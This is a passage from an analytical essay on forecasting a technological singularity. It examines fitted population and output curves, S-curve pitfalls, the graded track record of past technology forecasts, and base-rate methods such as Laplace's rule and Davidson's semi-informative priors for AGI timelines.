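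The two authors read a singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, and did not expect anything to become infinite. They took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as evidence that the change had begun. Their claim is difficult to test because they count slower growth as support for it, when faster growth would also have supported it.

Yakovenko's refit covers 10,000 BCE to 2023 and plots 1/N against time, where N is population, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight, and it reaches zero in 2030, close to the date calculated in 1960. Before about 1700, however, population followed a slower curve, whose singularity lies in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. If he is right, a forecaster in 1700 with good data and the right formula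 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because the growth that leads to the 2030 date had barely started.

After 2000 the points bend away from the straight line. Yakovenko therefore replaces the hyperbola with

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. Far from t₀ the τ² term hardly matters and growth looks hyperbolic. Near t₀ it keeps the bottom of the fraction above zero, so the infinity becomes a peak. His fit has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falling to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations, using births and deaths, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

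Yakovenko's formula is symmetrical about t₀, so it predicts that population will fall as fast after the peak as it rose before it. That decline comes from the choice of formula, since there are no data yet from after the peak. The predicted peak of 8.23 billion already looks too low, because at 70 million extra people a year, the world passed that number around the end of 2025.

### From population to economic output

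Population may be the wrong thing to measure, since in the last century or two people have used new technology more to get richer than to have more children. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, instead used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE at an estimated $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

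Roodman shows how growth can accelerate under ordinary economic theory. Imagine an economy with one unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling the workers, equipment and skills doubles output, just as building a copy of the whole economy would. Doubling technology, meaning know-how, as well lets each worker and machine produce twice as much, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, people add 4 units of each input instead of 1. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

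Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Robert Solow, who developed the best known of these models, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to grow past any limit eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Roodman objects that modelers impose the fixed rate instead of deriving it. Richer societies spend more on research, and models that include this almost never produce steady growth.

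Wars, plagues and lucky inventions also affect output, and Roodman wanted a model that allowed for them. In the technical version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power B, plus a random shock at every instant. He estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. He then simulated many alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE.

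He had hoped that the shocks would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable, but starting from 2019, the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

That last number is not convincing. Roodman states that his ranges cover random events and imprecise estimates of the model's constants but not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure, and his own test suggests that it does. For each of several years, he fitted the model to the earlier data, simulated what would come next, and checked where the real figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the highs and lows would come in no particular order, but growth was faster than the model predicted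 throughout the nineteenth century and has been slower for the last few decades.

The 2047 date also fits poorly with American output per person, which has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman replies that economists can't explain steady growth as simply as they can explain acceleration, so these two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration. That is possible, but we don't know how long such a pause would last, so the date would still be hard to predict.

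Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread and that delay is enough to rule it out. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinity as a hint that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could go sharply up or down. He considers AI the most likely cause of another boom.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

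*1960* (2019), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, explains both the long acceleration and its end by the number of people available to have ideas. For most of history, better technology meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventors, so growth got faster with each cycle. Alexander labels the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

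The loop's weak point was that people can have children only so fast, however much food there is, so technology was bound to outrun population at some stage. Then, in the twentieth century, couples began to have fewer children than they could feed. Population growth stopped accelerating around 1960. So did the growth of the world economy, which until then had been doubling in less and less time. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". Extra wealth therefore no longer led to a proportionate number of extra researchers.

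AI might restore the connection. If money can buy AI systems that do research, and the research produces more money, the loop could run again without population growth. Alexander thinks the systems would not need to be much smarter than people. A commenter objected that AI would help human researchers long before it replaced them. Alexander agreed, but doubted that help alone would be enough. If one AI system doubles a researcher's speed and a second adds nothing, more spending soon stops speeding up research.

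This account explains well why the old curve failed, because it ties the break to a visible change. It is less convincing about how reliable the curve was before then. Alexander says that an Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian extending the trend of their own day would all have predicted the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. Yakovenko's figures contradict this, because his trend before 1700 gives a date of 3130.

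Even if Alexander is right about AI, nobody can use the old population curve to date what comes next. The constant a in dN/dt = aN² measures how much each extra person added to the growth rate. A feedback loop that ran through AI would have a different constant, and it would start only when AI could do research largely without people. Ten thousand years of population records contain no information about that constant or the starting date.

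### Exponentials and S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 is probably the best-known forecast of a singularity. Fisher and Severini describe his reasoning. Any single technology follows an S-curve, but before it stalls, another takes over and starts a steeper one. Together, these curves add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns and traces it back through the evolution of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

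An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he picked 2045 because he expected the non-biological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. If he had chosen equality with all human intelligence instead, the threshold would have been about 30 doublings lower. The same kind of curve would then have given a date 30 years earlier if capacity doubles every year, or 15 years earlier if it doubles every six months. He gave no strong reason to choose a factor of a billion over a factor of one or a thousand.

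Theodore Modis argued that real growth has limits, and that an apparent exponential is the first half of an S-curve, which later levels off. Kurzweil accepts this for each individual technology, but he and Modis disagree about whether growth across successive technologies also levels off. Computing has moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, which supports Kurzweil's view of the past but does not show that another technology will be ready when the current one stalls.

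Modis's 72% ceiling for internet use failed even though he set it late, when most of the curve was visible. About two-thirds of American adults were already online in 2005. Smartphones probably helped push use past the ceiling by starting a second wave of adoption, much as Kurzweil would have expected. But internet use cannot exceed 100% of people, so Modis was right that there was a limit, even though he set it too low.

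Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this mistake is so common. The standard S-curve, the logistic, follows the equation

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Suppose a million people own a new device. If the ceiling is 100 million owners, the bracket is 0.99, and if it is a billion, the bracket is 0.999. The two growth rates differ by less than 1%, and ordinary errors in the sales figures would hide that. By the time 50 million people own one, the brackets are 0.5 and 0.95, and anybody can tell the two cases apart.

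Better data do not always solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues give a formula for S-curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. No number of exact measurements taken before that point can distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. A similar problem can arise in practice when the early buyers of a technology differ so much from everyone else that forecasters can learn little from them about when the rest will buy it or how many ever will.

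A forecaster can still use a computer to fit a logistic curve to early data and get a ceiling and a date for the bend. Sandberg and colleagues warn that such precision is spurious, and that the errors tend to go in one direction. In their simulated epidemic, each forecast put the turning point close to the day the forecast was made, until the real turning point arrived. Forecasters have made the same mistake outside simulations. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since, but production has continued to rise. A July 2020 paper predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher.

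So a forecast that a trend is about to flatten may reflect only this bias. The same mathematics doesn't support forecasts that the trend will continue either, because early data look much the same whether or not the trend later flattens. This applies to rising AI test scores as much as to oil or epidemics.

### What a good fit can show

A fit over thousands of years is strong evidence that growth sped up. Yakovenko calculates that if population had kept growing at the rate it did from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today, a fortieth of the real number. Even if historians' estimates of ancient populations are badly wrong, the errors are not large enough to close that gap.

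A curve's close fit to past growth is weak evidence that growth is heading for infinity. Roodman's technical paper describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology can grow faster and faster forever yet stay finite at every date. Hanson fitted the same long history with a sum of exponentials, which is also finite at every date. These curves can all pass close to the known points, and they differ most in the years ahead, where there is no data to check them against.

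Several of the fits give dates in the middle of this century, but they share most of their evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. People lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures for world output are largely the population figures multiplied by a constant. Johansen and Sornette add that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so a curve fitted to them may partly be fitting the output of another model.

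Very fast growth and superhuman AI can each occur without the other. To get from a date for runaway output to a date for superhuman AI, a forecaster also needs to argue that one causes the other and estimate the delay between them.

A forecaster can learn more by fitting the curve to older data and checking how well it predicts the recent data, as Roodman did. The size of the errors gives some idea of how far to trust the next extrapolation, but only while the causes of growth stay the same. The 1960 curve matched nineteen centuries of population estimates to within about 7%, but by 2023 it was too high by a factor of nearly seven.

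## How past technology forecasts scored

People have published thousands of technology forecasts whose dates have now passed, and researchers have graded several large collections of them. Most of these forecasters relied on expert opinion, scenarios, computer models or a general sense of where things were heading, rather than extending a fitted curve. A grader can check whether the predicted event happened at all and whether it happened when predicted, and forecasters have done noticeably better on the first than on the second.

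### Right about the event, wrong about the date

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) graded forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins worked for the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the study and chose the source documents. The sixteen documents that contained usable forecasts date from 1964 to 2000 and include *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA reports and United Nations projections of urban population. Fewer than a third of the forecasts in the final set were about technology.

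The team extracted 769 forecasts and judged 761 specific enough to assess. Researchers then looked for evidence of what had happened, normally from two independent sources, and determined the outcomes of 435. Mullins excluded 12 of these because the event had happened more than 23 years before or after the predicted date, and analysed the other 423.

Mullins gave each forecast two main grades. "Realization" means the event has happened, whatever the date. A forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 counts as realized, but a forecast that they will be commonplace by then does not. "Success" means the gap between the event and the predicted date was at most 30% of the time from the forecast to that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within it.

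| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 78 | 52 (67%) | 38 (49%) |
| Judging trends without figures | 36 | 25 (69%) | 15 (42%) |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 63 (59%) | 41 (38%) |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 64 (50%) | 40 (31%) |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 (33%) | 10 (17%) |
| All forecasts analysed | 423 | 236 (56%) | 152 (36%) |

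So 84 forecasts correctly predicted an event but got its date wrong. The window is generous, allowing a forecast made thirty years ahead to be off by nine years in either direction. Even so, about one in three of the events that happened fell outside it.

These percentages may not hold for long-range forecasts in general, because the researchers could not determine whether 326 of the 761 forecasts succeeded. The success rate would be 20% if all of those failed and 63% if they all succeeded.

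Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, found its results hard to learn from. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he points out that Mullins read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, forecasters in 1978 expected 55.2% of working-age Canadian women to be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because employment had reached 55% in 1985, before the window in which it would have counted as correct. A 1975 forecast accurately described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but Mullins marked it wrong too because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

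Mistakes like these lower the success rate, so some of the gap between 56% and 36% comes from the scoring. It is hard to say how much without grading the forecasts again. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

### Compared with guessing

To judge a success rate of 36%, we need to know how often a guess would succeed. Mullins imagined a guesser who picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead, for an event equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years (the predicted year and three on either side), so the guess succeeds 12% of the time (7/59). A thirty-year forecast has a window of 19 years and succeeds 32% of the time. The average over all 36 forecast lengths is 21%.

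Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing. The test doesn't support this for expert opinion, which scored 17%, compared with 21% for guessing. The test could only show that a method was *worse* than guessing, and with 58 forecasts, a difference this small could easily be luck. The conclusion is safe for measured trends, which scored 49%.

Mullins also reports that forecasts more than twenty years ahead were as accurate as ten-year ones. This is unsurprising because the window widens with the length of the forecast. The last column below shows the guesser's average chance of being right across the forecast lengths in each band.

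| Years ahead | Success rate | Guesser's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 | 37% | 31% |

Forecasters did nearly three times as well as the guesser when looking ten years ahead, but only slightly better when looking more than twenty years ahead. The comparison favors the guesser, though, because it assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, and 44% of the real ones had not happened by the time of the study. Someone guessing dates for the real list would have scored lower, so the forecasters' true lead was probably larger in every row.

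### Early and late

Mullins measured date errors in two ways. The absolute error is the number of years between the predicted date and the actual one. The signed error is the same number, but negative if the event came earlier than predicted. Forecasts from measured trends had an average absolute error of 5.4 years, and those from expert opinion 10 years. The signed errors mostly averaged close to zero, and Mullins concludes that long-range forecasters are as likely to put an event too early as too late.

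This holds only for the 236 events that happened, because the error in a forecast date cannot be measured until the event occurs. Many of the forecasts were for 2000 or earlier, and the events among them that had not occurred were already at least 18 years late. Most of the remaining events will be late if they ever happen.

The average date error can be misleading because it leaves out forecasts that have not come true. Of the 58 expert forecasts, 19 came true, on average about six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious. The other 39 had not come true. A singularity forecast made today also has no date error yet, and it will never have one if the singularity never happens.

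### Trends against experts

Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's collection come from one study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran in 1964 at RAND, an American research institute. Some of these forecasts are odd. For example, the experts expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The researchers who scored the forecasts gave this one an error of 42 years, but suspected that they were misreading forecasts like it. Mullins left out 12 forecasts, including this one. In five of the 12, the event had "happened" before anyone made the forecast.

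The trend forecasts come from only four documents, two of them by NASA. In one of the NASA reports, 19 of 28 forecasts from measured trends succeeded. Forecasters at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also used measured trends, but only 2 of their 10 forecasts succeeded, so following a trend doesn't guarantee success. Because the documents differ in authors, subject and period, we can't tell from Mullins's figures how much of the difference came from the method.

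An earlier study from the same firm, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), covered about 300 forecasts, all about technology. It also found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, but expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events came true. It concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If that is right, experts could settle whether a singularity will come, and curves could supply the date. Mullins's figures do not support this conclusion, because expert opinion came last on both counts, but they do not refute it either, because almost all of those experts were on one panel.

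Some subjects have been easier to forecast than others. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to grade the list, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for "What were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% of the forecasts earned an average grade of 2 or better. About 80% of those in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The judges gave top marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and some of the lowest marks to human hibernation lasting months.

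Computing forecasts probably did well because forecasters had a trend to follow. Components were getting cheaper and smaller every year, and many of the successful forecasts described things people would do once computers were cheap. Human hibernation had no similar trend of steady improvement. The 80% figure applies to uses of machines that already existed, so it shouldn't be carried over to singularity forecasts, even though most of them involve computers. Predictions about AI itself have a worse record.

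Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but rejects that reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. They described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%, so the 100 innovations on the main list must have been likelier than that.

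At least one collection scored better. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), examined forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and called their accuracy "respectably high". They warned that such studies are hard to compare because each group of researchers grades in its own way.

### How the error grows with distance

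Where a technology has a measured trend, researchers can work out how far wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by an average amount μ each year, plus or minus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster who has m years of data can only estimate μ, and this creates two sources of error:

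- The future shocks add up. After τ years their total has variance K²τ.
- The estimate of μ is slightly wrong, with variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m)

For short forecasts the first term dominates, and the typical error grows with the square root of τ. When the forecast covers a longer period than the past data, the second term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to τ. Farmer and Lafond tested the approach by making forecasts from past years, using only the data available then, and comparing them with what happened. The errors fitted the theory well once the model allowed for one year's shock partly carrying over into the next, which makes the errors larger.

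The simple formula also gives a rough estimate of the error in a forecast date. In this invented example, a forecaster has 20 years of data on a cost that falls by about 10% a year, K is 0.15, and the forecaster wants to know when the cost will reach some target.

| Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date | Chance of success under Mullins's 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 1.8 | 6 years | 39% |
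| 20 | factor of 2.6 | 9 years | 47% |
| 40 | factor of 5.2 | 16 years | 54% |

The typical error in the predicted date nearly triples between forecasts made ten years ahead and those made forty years ahead. Yet the longer-range forecasts are more likely to count as successes, because the window for success grows faster than the error. A study can therefore find no loss of accuracy over long periods even though the errors in the dates steadily grow.

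The forecaster in the example knows the target, but nobody knows the target for a singularity. If the example's target were ten times lower, the date would move another 23 years, which is more than the typical error in the bottom row.

### How much depends on the grader

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong, so he asked the research group Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, ignoring the fiction, and paid outsiders $5 for each correction to its spreadsheet.

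Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. Each writer's score leaves out the predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. The last column counts those predictions as wrong.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without ambiguous cases | Score counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
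| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's forecasts were impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

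The choice of how to count ambiguous predictions matters most in the smallest groups. On difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. He scores 83% by Karnofsky's method, which leaves out the ambiguous ones, and 50% if they count as wrong. Leaving them out is reasonable when nobody can tell what the writer meant, but it inflates the score when a clear prediction narrowly failed. Arb put both kinds in one category.

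Graders also have to decide whether to count a statement that something "may well" happen, which can't turn out false. Mullins excluded such statements, and a grader who accepts them will inflate the scores. Graders may disagree about predictions with several parts. If a writer correctly foresees a device but is wrong about who will use it, one grader may call the prediction mostly right and another may call it wrong.

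Most of the Big Three's predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average for that writer. Karnofsky's scores therefore mainly measure whether the predicted things happened. They support his modest claim that thoughtful people can say something useful about technology decades ahead, but they are poor evidence that anyone can predict when it will arrive.

The effect of lenient grading is easiest to see in Ray Kurzweil's scores for his own predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" and only three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers often repeat. He had also counted the same book's predictions as 108, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that count, with 89 entirely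 correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in all.

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He also counted some predictions that were still a few years from coming true as essentially correct, because he had predicted decades rather than single years. That is reasonable when judging a forecast of technology's general direction, but not when judging its dates, because a forecast can then be marked correct even if its date is wrong by a few years.

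Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, asked other people to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The corresponding figures from a second group of volunteers were 30% and 57%. Graders who require every part of a prediction to hold have put Kurzweil's accuracy at 20% or lower.

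Outside graders also marked the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's book. Karnofsky reports that 52% were graded outright false, and that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. For the 2009 predictions, the two groups were about equal. Because both sets come from the same author and book and were graded on similar scales, they are better evidence than Mullins's mixture of documents that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further into the future. Kurzweil's main mistake was to expect things too soon, and some of his 2019 predictions may still come true.

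Other futurists have also rated their own forecasts highly. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines graded forecasts that he and his colleagues made in the 1990s about 2025, and judged 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. Forecasters remember what they meant, which helps them interpret vague wording but also makes it easy to do so in their own favour.

### Why the scores are hard to use

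Muehlhauser looked for a study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided the usual faults but found none. Vague wording was a constant problem. For example, the 1964 RAND panel predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that can pass IQ tests but do nothing else. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check decades later if nobody has kept the relevant statistics.

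Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Most collections don't show how hard the predictions were either. Anyone can get a high score by making easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Karnofsky mentions two other studies with overall accuracy of 76% and 37%, and says he can't interpret the difference without knowing how hard the predictions were.

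The forecasters often had little reason to try hard to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran even the best-known exercises had ever checked their forecasts. Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments avoid many of these problems, but most of their questions look only months or a few years ahead.

Better grading would fix only some of this. The past forecasts were mostly about things with a history, such as populations, crops, rockets and computers, and forecasters could often see a smaller or more expensive version of what they were predicting, whereas a singularity has no earlier version. Mullins's 56% also depends on what forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s chose to write about, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that a singularity will happen. The figure would have been higher if they had made more cautious projections and fewer predictions of moon colonies.

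The date errors are easier to apply, because their causes also affect singularity forecasts. In 2005 Kurzweil forecast a singularity in 2045, forty years ahead. Under Mullins's rule he would be on time if it came between 2033 and 2057. Only 37% of the forecasts made more than twenty years ahead met that standard, and they were about events that people could recognise when they happened. Unless singularity forecasters have an advantage that the earlier ones lacked, 24 years is too narrow a range to be confident in.

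A forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, describes a pattern its author noticed while reading many old predictions. Educated opinion usually underestimated what technology would make possible. Futurists judged this much better but were often too optimistic about dates, and like everyone else they showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences or which inventions would sell. The author offers this as an impression and wishes someone would survey the predictions systematically. None of the large collections separates predictions in quite this way, though Arb labeled each one by whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture. Asimov got 11 right and 4 wrong on technology alone, leaving out the ambiguous ones. On everything else he got 12 right and 25 wrong.

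## Base rates for an event with no precedent

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and by the end of 2026 they had not succeeded. A forecaster can treat each of those 70 years as a failed attempt. An eighteenth-century formula turns this record into a probability, but the answer depends heavily on which attempts the forecaster counts.

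### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His reasoning also works for a run of failures. Suppose each year of research has the same chance p of producing AGI, and we know nothing about p, so every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely.

Mark p as a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each year, drop another random point on the line, and say that AGI arrives if the new point lands to the left of p. This happens with probability p, as it should. After n failures, n points lie to the right of p, so p is the leftmost of n + 1 points, which divide the line into n + 2 gaps. All the points landed at random in the same way, so the next one is equally likely to fall in any gap, and only the leftmost gap brings AGI. The chance of success next year is therefore

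1/(n + 2)

After 70 failures this is 1/72, or about 1.4%. If next year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because the other numbers cancel. That leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for AGI within ten years.

The chance reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097. A forecaster who used the rule in 1976, after 20 failures, would have put the median date in 1997. Each year without AGI moves the median two years later.

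### When to start counting

The table repeats the calculation for several starting points. All except the start of farming come from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy.

| Counting from | Reason for starting there | Failed years by 2026 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $1 billion could first buy roughly a brain's computing power | 26 | 27% |
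| 1956 | AI research began | 70 | 12% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1650 | Philosophers were trying to represent reasoning with symbols | 376 | 2.6% |
| About 8000 BC | Farming began | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Laplace's rule gives no reason to prefer one of these starting dates over another. The case for 1956 is that the Dartmouth workshop gave the field a name and a goal. But if AGI needs anything like a brain's computing power, nobody could have built it then, and the failures before 2000 are very weak evidence. Someone who starts with farming can argue that people have always tried to automate their work, and that AGI would complete that effort.

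The 0.1% figure is flawed because it counts a year in 3000 BC, when there were few people and no computers, as an attempt equal to a year of modern research. Davidson gives ancient years less weight, in proportion to world population, economic growth or technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as 139 to 220 modern years. If we add the 70 years since 1956, Laplace's rule gives a probability of roughly 3% to 5% for the next ten years.

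### A more realistic first guess

Laplace's rule also gives implausibly high starting probabilities. Before any failures, it puts the chance that the Dartmouth researchers would build AGI at 50% in their first year and 91% within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure is 99%.

Davidson's remedy is what he calls a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability that someone holds before considering a particular body of evidence, and Davidson bases his on general knowledge about how long hard research projects take. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

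1/(N + n/v)

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets v to 1. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1.

With N at 300, the annual chance of AGI falls only from 1/300 in 1956 to 1/370 in 2026, and the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 2.6%. The failures make little difference because someone who expected AGI to take about three centuries is not surprised that it hasn't arrived after 70 years. So the record of failure is a weak argument against AGI arriving soon, and a very low estimate has to come mainly from a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

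To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with four kinds of achievement:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He gets first-year chances from 1/3000 to 1/50, with a conservative estimate of 1/300.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** If there have been two in history, the chance should be below about 1/130.
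- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** The research project AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.
- **Other transformative technologies now under development.** If each had a first-year chance above 1/100, we should expect an implausible number of them to arrive within a decade.

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant comparison but describes all four arguments as fairly weak. A list of successes cannot show how many similar projects failed, and although he tries to allow for this, he has to judge how large the allowance should be. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

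### Why growing effort raises the estimate

Many more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research today should count for more. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work AGI requires.

When research effort grows faster, each year contains more of these trials. Research effort in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while Davidson estimates from published papers that the number of AI researchers has been growing by about 11% a year. Total effort rises by 1% about four times a year at 4.3% growth and more than ten times a year at 11%, so one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years of ordinary research.

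The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as about 40. With N at 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises from

16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 4.2%

to

40/(300 + 159 + 39) = 8.0%

Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the 300 stays the same, so the future trials have the larger effect. With Laplace's 2 in place of the 300, both versions would give about 20%. Steady growth therefore raises the estimate only for someone who already thought AGI would be hard.

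Davidson also counts 1% rises in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He expected the price of computing to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest system to rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2020:

| Trials counted in | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
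|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The computing figures are high partly because the central and high estimates give half their weight to a late start. Davidson's central estimate, which combines all three units and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His most aggressive inputs give 18% and 35%, so even they do not put the median date in this century.

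### Past changes in the speed of growth

Hanson uses the few occasions when the world economy switched to much faster growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models output since 2 million BC as a series of periods, each with its own steady doubling time. He gives rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Number of doublings |
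|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, which would fit a current doubling time nearer six years. If each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next change is already overdue. Hanson also considers the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which went through 16 doublings. This comparison puts the change at about 2075.

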